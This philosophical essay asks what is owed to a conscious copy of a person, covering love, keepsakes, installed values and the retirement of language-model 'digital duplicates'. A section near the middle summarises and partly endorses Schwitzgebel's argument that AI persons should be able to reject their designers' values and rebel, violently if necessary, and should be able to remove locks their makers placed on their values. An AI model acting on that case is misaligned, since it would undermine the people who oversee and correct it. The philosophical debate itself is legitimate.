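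Fletcher also considers the worry that sentimental value would demand too much of us, because we might have to look after other people's keepsakes as well as the people. He answers that we may only have to respect these keepsakes. Smashing your neighbour's wedding china would be wrong, but you might not have to pay to repair it. On this view, Ruth shouldn't smash the watch or throw it away while the copy longs for it. If she grows tired of it, she should probably offer it to the copy before she sells it.

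Ruth doesn't have to share the watch, however. If a mother leaves her ring to one of two daughters, the other may love it just as much, and lending it to her for her wedding would be kind, but her love doesn't make her a part-owner. The copy has a stronger claim if Ruth promised it the watch on Sundays, or if the multiple-occupancy theory is true and two people were there when Ruth's father handed over the watch. In the second case, they could fairly take turns with it.

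Ruth can't share her brother in this way, because he doesn't belong to her. If the copy writes to him, neither she nor anyone else may intercept the letter. She may tell him that she finds it upsetting and would rather he didn't reply, but she shouldn't lie to him about the copy to keep him away. After that it is up to him, and he may wonder whether he has any reason to love the copy.

### Mary Smith and her Replica

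In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a community where everyone over thirty uses a machine once a year. It destroys the person's brain and body, then builds a Replica with a younger body and all the person's apparent memories. Parfit supposes that he moves there and falls in love with a woman, Mary Smith. He claims that after she next uses the machine, he would and should love her Replica. The Replica is fully psychologically continuous with Mary and has an exactly similar body, so he thinks he could have only bad reasons for not loving her.

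Parfit thinks that love involves a shared history and is not just a response to a list of qualities. He says that someone who has spent months or years with Mary could therefore not simply replace her with her identical twin. Mary's Replica is different because she seems to remember that history.

The copy can't use this argument to show that Ruth's brother wrongs it by staying away. Parfit says explicitly that his "ought" is not the "ought" of morality but is closer to the one in "you ought to be pleased about your exam results". Someone who isn't pleased may be failing to respond to a good reason, but he wrongs nobody. The argument also concerns a woman who no longer exists, whereas Ruth is alive and at home. Foster (2018) explains in *What Matters in Love* that Bernard Williams thought our present conception of love would begin to break down in a world with several coexisting replicas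 of the same beloved. Parfit agreed about that world, and thought love could carry on as before only where replication doesn't branch.

### Loving someone with a past

Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, thinks love need not transfer even to a single Replica. He defends the philosopher Robert Kraut's analogy between love and proper names. Saul Kripke had argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of use that goes back to that person, whether or not the speaker can describe him correctly. Grau's example is someone whose only belief about the singer Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist". The belief is false, but it is still about Chubby Checker. Kraut suggested that love is similarly tied to a particular person and doesn't pass to somebody else who fits the same description.

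Grau rejects the obvious reply that people love each other for their qualities, all of which a Replica has. He says this confuses what leads us to love someone with whom we love. A man may first notice a woman because of her laugh, but he comes to love the woman. Kraut's view also allows some changes in a person to end love. Grau says that if he himself became horribly immoral, others would understand if his partner stopped loving him.

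Grau disagrees with Parfit mainly about why a shared past matters. He thinks Parfit values it for what it contributes to the present and future, such as memories that two people can talk about. A Replica can contribute these things as well as the original can. Grau thinks the past also matters in itself, and the Replica has only "a kind of simulated history".

In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau tests this with a different swap. Your close friend leaves for a planet exactly like Earth, where she will live as successfully as she would have here. You will never hear from her again, but an exact duplicate will take over her job and friendships. Grau expects you to feel that you have lost something, even though your friend is well and the duplicate has every quality you liked in her. He then asks you to imagine being the one who leaves. If your friend didn't mind, you might doubt that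 she had ever loved you.

It is hard to say why the past should matter so much. Grau accepts that any quality he could give as a reason for loving someone could also belong to somebody else. He argues that attachment to particular people is a basic human tendency, neither rational nor irrational, which gives us reasons and needs no more justification than concern for ourselves does. He cites Mark Johnston, who says we find this kind of concern utterly natural and that critical reflection has not so far shown it to be unreasonable.

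This defends the brother well if he feels nothing for the copy, but it gives no grounds for criticising him if he grows fond of it. Grau thinks people might well fall in love with a duplicate, and he objects only to transferring love as if there were no difference between the duplicate and the original. He notes that when one person divides into two, both have the same past. If the scan divided Ruth, then the copy has as real a history with her brother as she has. But if Otsuka is right that a machine can only replace people, the copy's history with the brother is simulated.

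### Which reasons for love a copy inherits

Milligan agrees that we might be unable to resist loving a Replica, and that we might have good reasons to love her. But he thinks these may not be the reasons we had for loving the original. Parfit tells us too little about Mary to settle this, so Milligan turns to *Solaris*.

Some of Kelvin's reasons for loving Rheya apply only to her, since she was there when he was sad and came to love him through her own choices. Others, such as her sense of humour, apply to her double too. Kelvin also has reasons to love the double that never applied to Rheya. The double is vulnerable in a way Rheya was not, and she shares his strange situation on the space station. She also came partly from his desires and guilt, so he is something like a parent to her.

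Ruth's brother could sort his reasons in the same way. Perhaps Ruth took him in when he lost his job, while the copy only seems to remember doing so. Both laugh at his jokes, but only the copy is in a laboratory where it knows nobody.

Milligan also argues that love for a double takes time. When Kelvin loved his wife, Rheya, some of his desires came to depend on her being well, and such dependence develops slowly. The double loves Kelvin immediately because she starts with Rheya's feelings, but Kelvin may at first have reasons to come to love her without loving her yet. Similarly, the copy will love Ruth's brother as much as Ruth does on the night it wakes, but he can't reasonably be expected to love it back by the next morning.

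One of Milligan's contrasts fits lovers better than siblings. He thinks Rheya's love was incredible good luck for Kelvin, whereas the double's love, like a parent's, was only to be expected. But brothers and sisters seldom earn each other's love, so Ruth's brother has less reason to mind that the copy already loved him when it was made. Milligan also shows only that two promising examples fail to duplicate all of love's reasons. He doesn't claim that nobody could construct a better one.

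### When a loved one divides

Kelvin's wife is dead, so he never has to choose between her and her double. Blumson and Joaquin (2024), in *Love and Fission*, discuss a television series in which a wife does face that problem. In *Living with Yourself*, Kate's husband, Miles, has a treatment that creates a clone with his memories and personality. The treatment should have killed the original Miles, but he wakes up in a shallow grave, and both men come home to Kate. Blumson and Joaquin argue that the following claims conflict:

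1. Love is constant. If Kate loves Miles, she goes on loving anyone he survives as.
2. Love is exclusive. While Kate loves one person, she loves nobody else.
3. People can divide. Miles survives as two separate men.

Constancy requires Kate to love both men, and exclusivity requires her to love at most one. If constancy and exclusivity are part of what love is, nobody can divide. If they are duties instead, Kate can't fulfil both, so division would put her in a moral dilemma.

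Weakening constancy doesn't solve the problem, because even if love had to last only a week, Miles could divide partway through it. The multiple-occupancy theory doesn't solve it either. On that theory, Kate already loved two men who shared a body. We could allow this if exclusive love may include everyone in one body, but after the treatment the men have separate bodies. Blumson and Joaquin would rather give up exclusivity, because they think Kate loves both men.

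They distinguish this case from mere duplication, in which Miles does not survive as the new man. In that case, constancy would not require Kate to love the clone, and they accept the common view that nobody should replace a loved one with a mere duplicate. Whether Kate has a conflict therefore depends partly on which theory of survival is true.

The problem is easier for Ruth's brother, because nobody expects a man to love only one sister. If Ruth survives as both the woman at home and the copy, he can be constant by loving both. He needn't disagree with Grau either, because, as Blumson and Joaquin point out, someone can be irreplaceable without being the only person you love. He could love the copy without letting it take Ruth's place.

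His time is harder to divide than his love. If he has twenty free Sundays a year and has always spent them with Ruth, he might now give ten to the copy. Ruth may be hurt, but she was never entitled to all of them. If Ruth had a husband, he would be in Kate's position, and the copy might long to live with him. Even if constancy required the husband to love the copy, he wouldn't necessarily owe it a marriage.

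### How people expect to feel about duplicates

Philosophers who discuss these cases often rely on their own reactions. For *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability* (2013), Grau and Pury instead collected questionnaires from 162 people, recruited through philosophy blogs, general-interest websites and a site that pays people to take part in research.

The participants first read a story about the mathematician Kurt Gödel. In the story, a man called Schmidt really proved the theorem that made Gödel famous, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. Grau and Pury asked whom John is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel". Sixty-six people chose the man who proved the theorem, as if a name refers to whoever fits the description. The other 96 chose the man who took the credit, which is Kripke's answer.

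The participants then imagined exact duplicates replacing their shoes, a pet, someone they loved and an acquaintance such as a regular waiter. In each case the original would be destroyed, painlessly if it was alive. They rated how appropriate it would be to feel the same way about the duplicate, and how likely they would be to do so, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The table gives the average ratings.

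| Duplicate of | Appropriate, the 66 | Appropriate, the 96 | Likely, the 66 | Likely, the 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loved one | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| A pet | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| An acquaintance | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Shoes | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The 96 people who gave Kripke's answer rated loved ones and pets as significantly less replaceable than the other 66 did. The differences for acquaintances and shoes could easily be due to chance. Even for loved ones the effect was small, and people's answers about Gödel explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Both groups rated loved ones below the middle of the replaceability scale. So even the 66, whose view of names was closer to Parfit's view of love, did not on average share his attitude to Mary's Replica.

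Grau and Pury also asked about a second pair of shoes. Some participants imagined the pair was a gift from a friend, and the rest imagined it was their favourite. The first group gave an average rating of 4.5 for how appropriate it would be to feel the same way about a duplicate, and the second group gave 5.1. Fletcher's account would lead us to expect this difference, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

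Participants also rated how appropriate it would be for a loved one's duplicate to feel the same way about them as the original had. The average was 3.7, compared with about 2.8 for participants feeling the same way about the duplicate. Grau and Pury don't report a test of this difference, but it fits Milligan's suggestion that a double can love us before we can love her.

Every question assumed that the original would no longer exist, so we can learn little from these results about how a man would feel about a copy of his living sister. The answers are also only predictions, since none of the respondents had ever met a copy of a person.

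Better evidence about feelings would not settle what anyone owes, because people can feel nothing for someone they have wronged. It could still affect duties indirectly. If most people would find it distressing to meet a copy of a sister, the laboratory should warn Ruth's brother before the copy rings him. If hardly anyone could love a copy within a month, nobody should blame him for failing to. The participants distinguished what they would feel from what they should feel. They thought that feeling the same way about a replaced acquaintance was more likely than it was appropriate. Grau and Pury suspect that we tend to see acquaintances in terms of the jobs they do.

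Strong feelings about an object's past can also be a poor guide to how to treat it. Grau and Pury mention an earlier finding that most people would not want to wear Hitler's sweater, even if someone had unravelled it and knitted it into a new one. The wool can't hurt them, and they would hardly say it deserved their dislike. If people recoil from copies in the same way, that feeling is a poor reason to treat a conscious copy badly.

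### Whether "sentimental" is a criticism

Ruth might dismiss the copy's longing for the watch as sentimental. Fletcher separates two meanings of the word. In "sentimental value" it refers only to a connection with feelings and relationships. As a criticism it means something like "mawkish" and implies that someone has made a particular mistake, such as a father thinking his child's painting is a masterpiece or a woman staying in a beloved house she can't afford. Fletcher also cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a man so fond of an old shirt that he wears it in a freezing gale. There is nothing wrong with liking the shirt, but he should have put on something warmer.

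Calling an attachment sentimental therefore doesn't show that it matters less unless the critic can say what the mistake is. If the copy spent its electricity money on a lawsuit over the watch, it would make the same mistake as the woman in the house. Ruth would make it too if she ran up debts to keep the copy in luxury because it laughed like her father.

People can be criticized for too little sentimentality as well as too much. When a wealthy family paid for a $2.3 million project to clone their dog, Missy, some people told them to get over her. Grau thinks the family may not have been sentimental enough, because if they could transfer their love to another dog with the same coat and temperament, perhaps they had never really loved Missy.

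Sentimental value can't fully justify a claim to care. Ruth's love for her father's watch gives her a reason to have it repaired, and gives a stranger a reason not to step on it. If the copy were only a keepsake, a stranger would owe it no more than that. A digital copy may have only this kind of value, as software that talks like a dead relative does for some mourners. But if the copy is conscious and lonely, a stranger has some reason to help it, even if he feels nothing for it. The copy might even object if Ruth looked after it only because it reminded her of her father, since she might lose interest if its laugh changed.

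## Preserving values and habits, or caring for the one who has them

The copy's laugh and convictions might change. Suppose in its second year it befriends Dalia, a technician who grew up in a besieged town. Soldiers broke the siege when she was nine, and she thinks she would have starved without them. The copy woke with Ruth's belief that war is always wrong, and it has no good answer to Dalia. It starts reading about the siege.

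If Ruth must preserve what the copy got from her, she might have any of four duties:

- not to edit the copy's values
- to help the copy live by them
- to stop the copy drifting away from them
- to see that the values survive somewhere, even if the copy does not

As long as the copy is a convinced pacifist, Ruth can fulfil all of these duties at once. She can leave its mind alone, help it find work that has nothing to do with weapons, send it memoirs by conscientious objectors and leave money to a peace library. Once it has doubts, the duties conflict. The surest way to stop the drift would be to have the laboratory erase the copy's memories of Dalia, but that would be editing its mind. Ruth could ask the laboratory to move Dalia to another building instead, but that would make it harder for the copy to live by another habit it got from her, facing awkward arguments honestly. Ruth might not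 need this copy at all to keep the values alive somewhere, since the laboratory still has the scan and could start another copy that has never met Dalia.

Strangers probably have as much of a duty not to edit the copy as Ruth does. If Ruth also has a maker's duty to look after the copy's welfare, that includes helping it live by its values, and what she has to do will change as the copy does. If it decides that some wars are just, she might have to help it write to soldiers' families. But a duty to stop the copy from drifting away from pacifism, or to keep pacifism going somewhere, would require her to act for the sake of pacifism, perhaps against the copy's wishes.

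### The Nineteenth-Century Russian

People sometimes ask others to hold them to their present values. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

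Parfit thinks the wife might well believe that her husband can't release her from her promise. He contrasts the case with a promise never to give someone cigarettes, even if he pleads for them. We can ignore the pleading because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, but the husband is thinking clearly. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. So if the wife is still bound, she must have made her promise to somebody else. She may think of the young man she married as an earlier self, whom her cynical husband has replaced. Her promise would then be like a promise to a dead friend to help his children, which nobody is left to cancel.

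Parfit says only that the wife's attitude is more plausible if a person's survival, like a nation's, consists in connections that can weaken. He doesn't claim that his view of identity entails it. He adds that you can promise to help a friend and all her later selves, but if you promise that all your own later selves will help her, she can plausibly reply that you can bind only your present self.

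The young Russian gets round this limit by binding his wife, who gave her word. But if his older self is someone else, that man agreed to nothing, and it is doubtful whether the young man had any right to give away estates that somebody else was going to inherit. He seems to have less authority over the older man the more sharply he separates himself from him.

His wife's promise also concerns the land, not what he thinks, so she can keep it by withholding her consent, however cynical he becomes. Suppose that before the scan Ruth made her brother promise never to help the copy get a job in an arms factory. He should probably keep that promise, and we don't need earlier selves to explain why, because Ruth is still a pacifist and can hold him to it. The copy can ask someone else for a reference. But if he had promised to stop the copy changing its mind, the promise would give him no right to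 do so, just as promising a friend to lock up her neighbour gives you no right to lock him up.

An original who says that her copy must not change faces another difficulty, because she may change first. Suppose Dalia befriends Ruth instead, and Ruth gives up pacifism while the copy keeps it. If the woman who entered the scanner has a claim that whoever continues her must stay a pacifist, she has it against Ruth as much as against the copy. The copy could then enforce that claim by hiding Ruth's books, which hardly anyone would accept.

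### Cloning and the open future

The usual worry about human cloning is that people will expect a clone to live as the original did. Opponents of cloning often appeal to what Joel Feinberg, in 1980, called the child's right to an open future. Some rights, such as the right to practise a religion freely, belong only to autonomous adults, but other people can violate them in advance, while the child is too young to use them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes these as rights in escrow, held by a trustee until the child grows up. Feinberg's example is cutting off a child's legs, which violates her right to walk later. It is less clear how cloning would violate such a right, and *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* reports that philosophers are far from agreeing about it.

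One suggestion is that a clone would know too much about how their life will go. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that people have a right to ignorance about this. The Personalist Project illustrates the point with an example from Leon Kass, in which a couple clone the pianist Arthur Rubinstein. They chose Rubinstein for his career, so they would surely sit the boy at a piano early. He would know what everyone expected of him and might find that crushing.

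The bioethicist Dan Brock thinks this objection gets its force from the false belief that people with the same genes can't make themselves into different people. According to a university outline of his argument, *Dan Brock, "Cloning Human Beings," 1998*, he adds that a younger brother can't complain that his older brother's example prevents him from making his own life. The outline also questions this comparison, because a family is a group whose influence leaves room for change, whereas genes come from one individual and act at the start. *Cloning (3)* (2003), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, accepts that there is value in not knowing your future, but points out that genes predict a life so weakly that a clone would learn little more about their future than the child of two world-class violinists does.

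These replies are much less reassuring about Ruth's copy, which shares her convictions and memories as well. If talking to Dalia would change Ruth's mind about war, it would probably change the copy's too. But Rubinstein had finished his career before anyone could clone him, while Ruth and her copy enter their fifties together, so the copy can't look up what it will do next. If the laboratory had waited ten years before running the scan, the copy would wake with the mind of a fifty-year-old and meet a woman of sixty who could tell it when it was likely to tire of swimming. If it preferred not to know, she should keep quiet, and so should her brother and anyone else who knew.

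Feinberg's right would protect the copy mainly before it wakes, because afterwards it is an adult and can exercise its own rights. Suppose the company wanted its product to stay faithful and built the copy so that no argument or experience could weaken its pacifism. That would be a little like cutting off the child's legs, because the copy would wake unable to do something other adults have a right to do. In *Cloning Human Beings*, Brock accepts that parents may shape their children within limits, but he says that the more a reproductive choice settles what another person will be like, the more weight that person's interests should have. Copying a mind settles almost everything about what the new person is like at first.

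### Freedom to revise installed values

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, ask how far the makers of a conscious machine may control its values. They imagine two space probes. Engineers build Sun Probe to want nothing more than to plunge into the Sun while sending back scientific data. It sets off as soon as it wakes, and three days later it dies in ecstasy, convinced that it chose its mission freely. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to robot school and becomes a solar scientist. It then makes the same plunge with the same reasoning and joy.

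Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more autonomous, because it had years to consider other ways of living. They propose that any AI able to reflect on its values as humans do should have a long enough opportunity "to explore, discover, and possibly alter" them. They call it "a teasing half-gift" if its makers give it the ability to reflect but not the opportunity.

Like Sun Probe, the copy woke with its values already in place, but it remembers arriving at them gradually, as Second Probe did. That memory may make its pacifism more its own than Sun Probe's mission was, but it doesn't justify keeping Dalia away. Ruth could have changed her mind later, and a copy that can't has lost part of what it was supposed to inherit.

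Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree with the philosopher Steve Petersen, who sees nothing wrong with building servants that enjoy serving, as long as their desires would survive good reflection. Someone could use Petersen's test to defend locking in the copy's pacifism, but the lock would be unnecessary if the copy would keep its pacifism after reflection, and if it would not, the company would be preserving a belief that the copy had good reason to drop. A lock might still be useful against a hacker who wanted to turn the copy into a weapons designer, but the copy should decide whether to have one and should be able to remove it.

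In a later draft paper, Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues against building conscious AIs that will always share or serve human aims. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. By a person he means a being with moral standing similar to a human's. He argues:

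1. Safe and aligned AI systems can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is devoted to a girl called Josie and perfectly content. Klara may in some sense be able to rebel, although she never would. To cover her case, he offers a version of the argument in which AI persons need a tendency to reconsider their designers' values and an inclination to rebel if people oppress them. He thinks human children need the same tendency. They may come to agree with their parents, but nobody should guarantee this in advance. He concedes that classical utilitarians will probably disagree with him, since a world full of delighted servants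 would contain a lot of pleasure. He would also allow an exception if a safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity.

On the day it wakes, the copy agrees with Ruth about almost everything, so its goals match hers. This seems harmless, since Ruth stands up for herself and the copy will too, even against her. But the copy also shares Ruth's pacifism, which is more awkward for Schwitzgebel, who thinks that persons should be ready to rebel, violently if necessary, when others treat them badly enough. A pacifist with plenty of self-respect might only go on strike. If a company owned a thousand copies of Ruth, it would benefit from their never fighting back, and it might call this respect for Ruth's values.

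Pruss (2026) gives a Kantian argument against designing digital persons at all. He argues that people make artifacts for their own purposes, and that they have no right to impose a purpose on a person, even the purpose of living its own free life. If he is right, the company should never have made the copy, and would make matters worse by continuing to control what the copy cares about.

### Keeping what already has value

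The best case for preservation comes from philosophers who think we should often keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with a better one. G. A. Cohen defends this view, a non-political conservatism, in *Rescuing conservatism*. Suppose you can gain something worth 5 units without losing anything, or gain something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. You are 5 units better off either way, so someone who cares only about total value will be indifferent. Cohen thinks we should be reluctant to destroy the thing we already have.

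Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, considers three ideas behind this reluctance: we can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it; we can value it because of its special relation to us; and we should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person mistreats the first statue by treating it as a mere vessel for beauty.

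Scheffler (2012) holds in *The Afterlife* that to value something is to believe it is valuable, to be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and to see reasons to act on its behalf. He finds "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. To illustrate this, he asks how you would feel if you knew that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He expects that you would be dismayed without first weighing the lost joy against the suffering that would end. People want to preserve practices and ways of life as well as objects. Scheffler thinks wills matter to us largely because they let us help sustain what we care about after we die.

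Ruth's wish to see pacifism continue is therefore ordinary, but a critic could still dismiss it as attachment to whatever happens to exist. *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that people have an irrational bias towards the status quo, and that these philosophers have turned it into a principle. Nebel reports Scheffler's answer that to value something in the full sense we must be attached to it, and we can't be attached to what we have never been acquainted with. For example, nobody can be as attached to the friends she will make next year as to the friends she has now. This explains why we favour existing things, but not how strongly we should favour them.

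### Whether traits are like statues

What this implies for the copy depends on whether Ruth wants to preserve pacifism in general or the copy's own pacifism. Many other people are pacifists, so the copy's change of mind hardly threatens pacifism in general. The copy's own pacifism is part of how it thinks, and the copy has a say in that, whereas a statue has no opinion about whether to remain a statue. If Ruth kept the copy a pacifist because pacifism is valuable, she would be treating the copy as a vessel for value, which is what Cohen objected to in the case of the statue.

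Pacifism is also partly a belief, so it can be mistaken in a way that a statue can't. We can reasonably keep the slightly worse of two statues, but if Dalia has convinced the copy that some wars are justified, it can't go on believing that none are merely because it always has. It can still hesitate to abandon a conviction that has guided its life, and Cohen's view may give it a reason to do so.

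Nebel defends a different kind of conservatism, on which if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when being preserved is good for it. He is inclined to include works of art, friendships and ecosystems as well as people. It is hard to see how a trait could qualify, since giving up a habit like nail-biting isn't bad for the habit. The copy clearly qualifies, so we should ask whether remaining a pacifist would be good for it.

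Conservatives often want to restore things as well as keep them. Nebel imagines that All Souls College, Oxford, which Cohen loved, turns into a Christian rock record label. He thinks Cohen would surely want to reverse the change if that were possible. The laboratory could likewise use its scan to restore the copy's pacifism. But the copy, unlike a college, can object to being restored. It might also lose two years of thought and the friendship that changed its mind.

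A 2014 summary of Seana Shiffrin's *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* describes another reply to Scheffler. Shiffrin suggests that the asteroid would dismay us mainly because it would end the human practice of valuing things, rather than because it would destroy our particular projects. If she is right, Ruth needn't think the worst has happened when the copy takes Dalia's story seriously and reaches a new conclusion, because the copy still values things.

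### Habits of no special worth

Swimming before breakfast is pleasant and healthy, but few people would preserve the habit as they would a fine statue. Nebel points out that we have no reason to keep a pleasant sensation if we could have a better one. If swimming matters only because the copy enjoys it, the copy might as well switch to cycling when it enjoys that more.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, thinks people can have reason to keep things that aren't especially valuable. His example is a pencil eraser that Cohen was fond of despite knowing it was nothing special. Quigley argues that we become attached to the familiar things that make up our lives, and that losing them hurts. He also defends the tendency to form such attachments, because someone who is always looking for improvements, and would trade in a spouse for a slightly better one, is likely to be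 unhappy.

This would explain why the company shouldn't replace the copy's simulated lake with a slightly better cycle track while the copy still loves to swim. The copy would be the one in pain, and the company would have a reason to avoid causing that pain for as long as the attachment lasted. If the copy loses interest in swimming on its own, nobody has taken anything away from it. Ruth may be sorry, because she liked sharing the habit, but the copy hasn't wronged her. Quigley's argument for accepting what we have also applies to the copy as it now is. Two years after the scan, Ruth has a copy that reads about sieges, and she could try to be content with it.

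### Whether the original has a special duty

If we should preserve valuable things for their own sake, then everyone who can protect them has a reason to do so, not only Ruth. On Scheffler's view, the reason belongs to whoever values the thing. A pacifist in Lisbon who has never heard of Ruth has the same kind of reason as Ruth to preserve pacifism, and Ruth would lose her reason if she stopped valuing it.

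Cohen's idea that we can value things because of their relation to us gives Ruth in particular a reason to care about these convictions and habits, because they were hers first. But that reason doesn't create an obligation to anyone, just as Cohen would have wronged nobody by throwing away his eraser. And if Ruth wants her pacifism to outlast her, she can write the book about conscientious objectors or give money to the library without involving the copy.

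If Ruth did have a duty to preserve her values, it could work against the copy. Suppose the copy gives up pacifism, and Ruth asks the laboratory to delete it and start a new one from the scan. The new copy would share her values. Kamm (2000), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, imagines that other people care about you only as an example of your type, so a duplicate would suit them just as well. She argues that your right to life would still be as strong as anyone's, "because you are not replaceable to yourself". The copy could make the same point to Ruth, even though it no longer shares her pacifism.

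## Keeping or deleting the digital duplicates that exist now

A conscious copy can object that it is not replaceable to itself. A digital duplicate can print the same sentence, but it has no experiences, so any duty to keep it must be owed to someone else, such as Ruth or a brother who likes talking to it. Iglesias and colleagues assume that every duplicate that engineers can build now or in the near future lacks experiences.

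Such software is already on sale. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the public web pages of 93 products. Fifty-three commemorate or imitate dead people, 17 do the same for pets, and the other 23 offer tools for imitating someone's voice, looks or personality.

### Fitting a language model to one person

A language model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the words before it. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes two ways of fitting such a model to one person. In fine-tuning, engineers would train the model further on Ruth's letters and transcripts of her recordings, so that its predictions match her tone and favourite phrases more closely. In retrieval, the software searches a store of her documents whenever somebody asks a question, and the model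 uses the results to answer. Engineers can combine the two.

The result has gaps. If Ruth never wrote about where she learned to swim, the duplicate may produce a plausible guess based on what other people have written. Even if the answer is in its store, it may get it wrong, because language models sometimes generate false statements that sound confident. It can also be right for the wrong reason, for example if it outputs that Ruth loves swimming based on the fact that many women her age do. The duplicate also doesn't change after training, so if Ruth gives up pacifism next year, it will keep generating arguments for pacifism until somebody retrains it.

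In the best-known test, Anna Strasser, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, with his consent. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Annoni and colleagues emphasise that experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell his answers from the model's. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, emphasise that even experts found it difficult and that people without a background in philosophy did no better than chance. Both descriptions can be accurate. Random guessing among the five answers would pick Dennett's about twice in ten tries, so an expert could do much better than that and still make many mistakes.

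Evidence on how well duplicates match ordinary people is mixed. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's questionnaire answers about as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. But *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, which compared duplicates with their human counterparts across many subjects, found that they captured individual thinking only minimally better than "empty personas", which contain no details about any particular person. The duplicates did slightly better at ranking people, for example by how likely each was to welcome a policy. Ruth's duplicate could therefore sound very like her and still be a poor guide to how she would have answered a new question.

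### What a duplicate can do for someone who has died

Iglesias and colleagues think people want longer lives for three main reasons: to go on having experiences, to leave a mark on the world, and to keep up their relationships and help the people they love. A duplicate can't give anyone more experiences, but they argue it can partly achieve the other two.

They imagine a novelist who learns that she has Alzheimer's disease when she has written 80 per cent of her last book. She fine-tunes a model on everything she has written, gives it a detailed outline of the ending and asks her spouse to run the model after she dies. They think that if the model produces an ending she would have endorsed, it is right to say that she finished the novel through her duplicate.

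Their argument depends on a difference between wanting to experience something and wanting something to happen. If you hope to see Halley's Comet in old age and are in a coma when it returns, you have missed it. But if you hope your side will win a war, your hope can come true after your death. They think wanting a novel finished is like wanting a war won. Similarly, if Ruth trained a duplicate to complete her book about conscientious objectors and her brother deleted the duplicate the week after her funeral, he would frustrate a plan she had made.

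Iglesias and colleagues also ask whether you could want a duplicate for your own sake. Suppose a nuclear missile will hit your building within a minute, and you can press a button to create a perfect duplicate of yourself somewhere else. They are unsure whether you would have a self-interested reason to press it. They tentatively suggest that we have the most reason for self-interested concern about someone who has our living brain, less about a conscious replica, and less still about a duplicate. Since these relations come in degrees, the novelist might rationally spend her last clear months training her duplicate. But her reason for training it would not oblige her spouse to run it without a further reason, such as a promise.

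Critics doubt that a duplicate can deliver even these goods. *Who Achieves What?* (2025) points out that these supposedly objective goods have a subjective side. Finishing a book may be valuable partly because someone achieves it. If a climber dies just below a summit and a drone carries her flag to the top, she still hasn't climbed the mountain. The novelist has a better claim to the achievement than the climber, because she wrote most of the book and planned the rest. Ruth is only halfway through her book, and if she leaves no outline, the duplicate will have to invent so much that it is hard to call the result her achievement.

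Battisti (2025), in *The Authenticity Requirement*, argues that using duplicates for these purposes can be self-defeating. For example, if Ruth's brother wants to go on talking to Ruth, software that sounds like her doesn't give him what he wants. Iglesias and colleagues compare such conversations to a woman's continuing to talk to her husband while he is in a coma. He may experience nothing, but it would seem wrong to tell her that their relationship has no value. The comparison is imperfect because the husband is still the man she married, while the duplicate was never the brother's sister. The brother might still value the duplicate as a way of remembering Ruth.

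Lazaridis (2025) thinks duplicates could plausibly help with some of these aims, but holds in *Digital Doppelgängers* that they will matter when they are conscious. If he means they will then matter for their own sake, Iglesias and colleagues can agree, because their argument only requires duplicates to matter to people, as Ruth's father's watch does.

### Retiring a duplicate

A duplicate may outlast its purpose, for example when it has finished the novel or when the mourners who used it have died or no longer need it. In *Bytes the Dust*, Barnhart, Comerci and Braun (2025) discuss how to decommission a duplicate, that is, to withdraw it, dismantle it or make it unable to serve its original aims. They think how to do this depends partly on whether we regard the duplicate as a proxy for the person or as an extension of them.

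A proxy makes decisions or writes on someone's behalf without being her, as an agent might. After her death it is like something she owned. An extension carries on part of her identity and relationships, so what remains is more like a corpse made of information. The difference affects each of the three things people could do with Ruth's duplicate:

- **Archive it.** An archived proxy is a historical record. An archived extension is more like a grave that relatives can visit, and may need more careful upkeep.
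- **Use it for something else.** Engineers could use a proxy to help them build better duplicates. Making an extension write erotica, when the author never wrote any, would be like using her corpse as a puppet.
- **Destroy it.** Destroying a proxy is like throwing out a possession. Destroying an extension may call for some kind of ceremony.

Even if the duplicate is an extension of Ruth, her family needn't keep it forever. People bury or cremate the dead out of respect. Barnhart and colleagues add that someone who regards a duplicate as part of herself may still want it destroyed once it has served its purpose.

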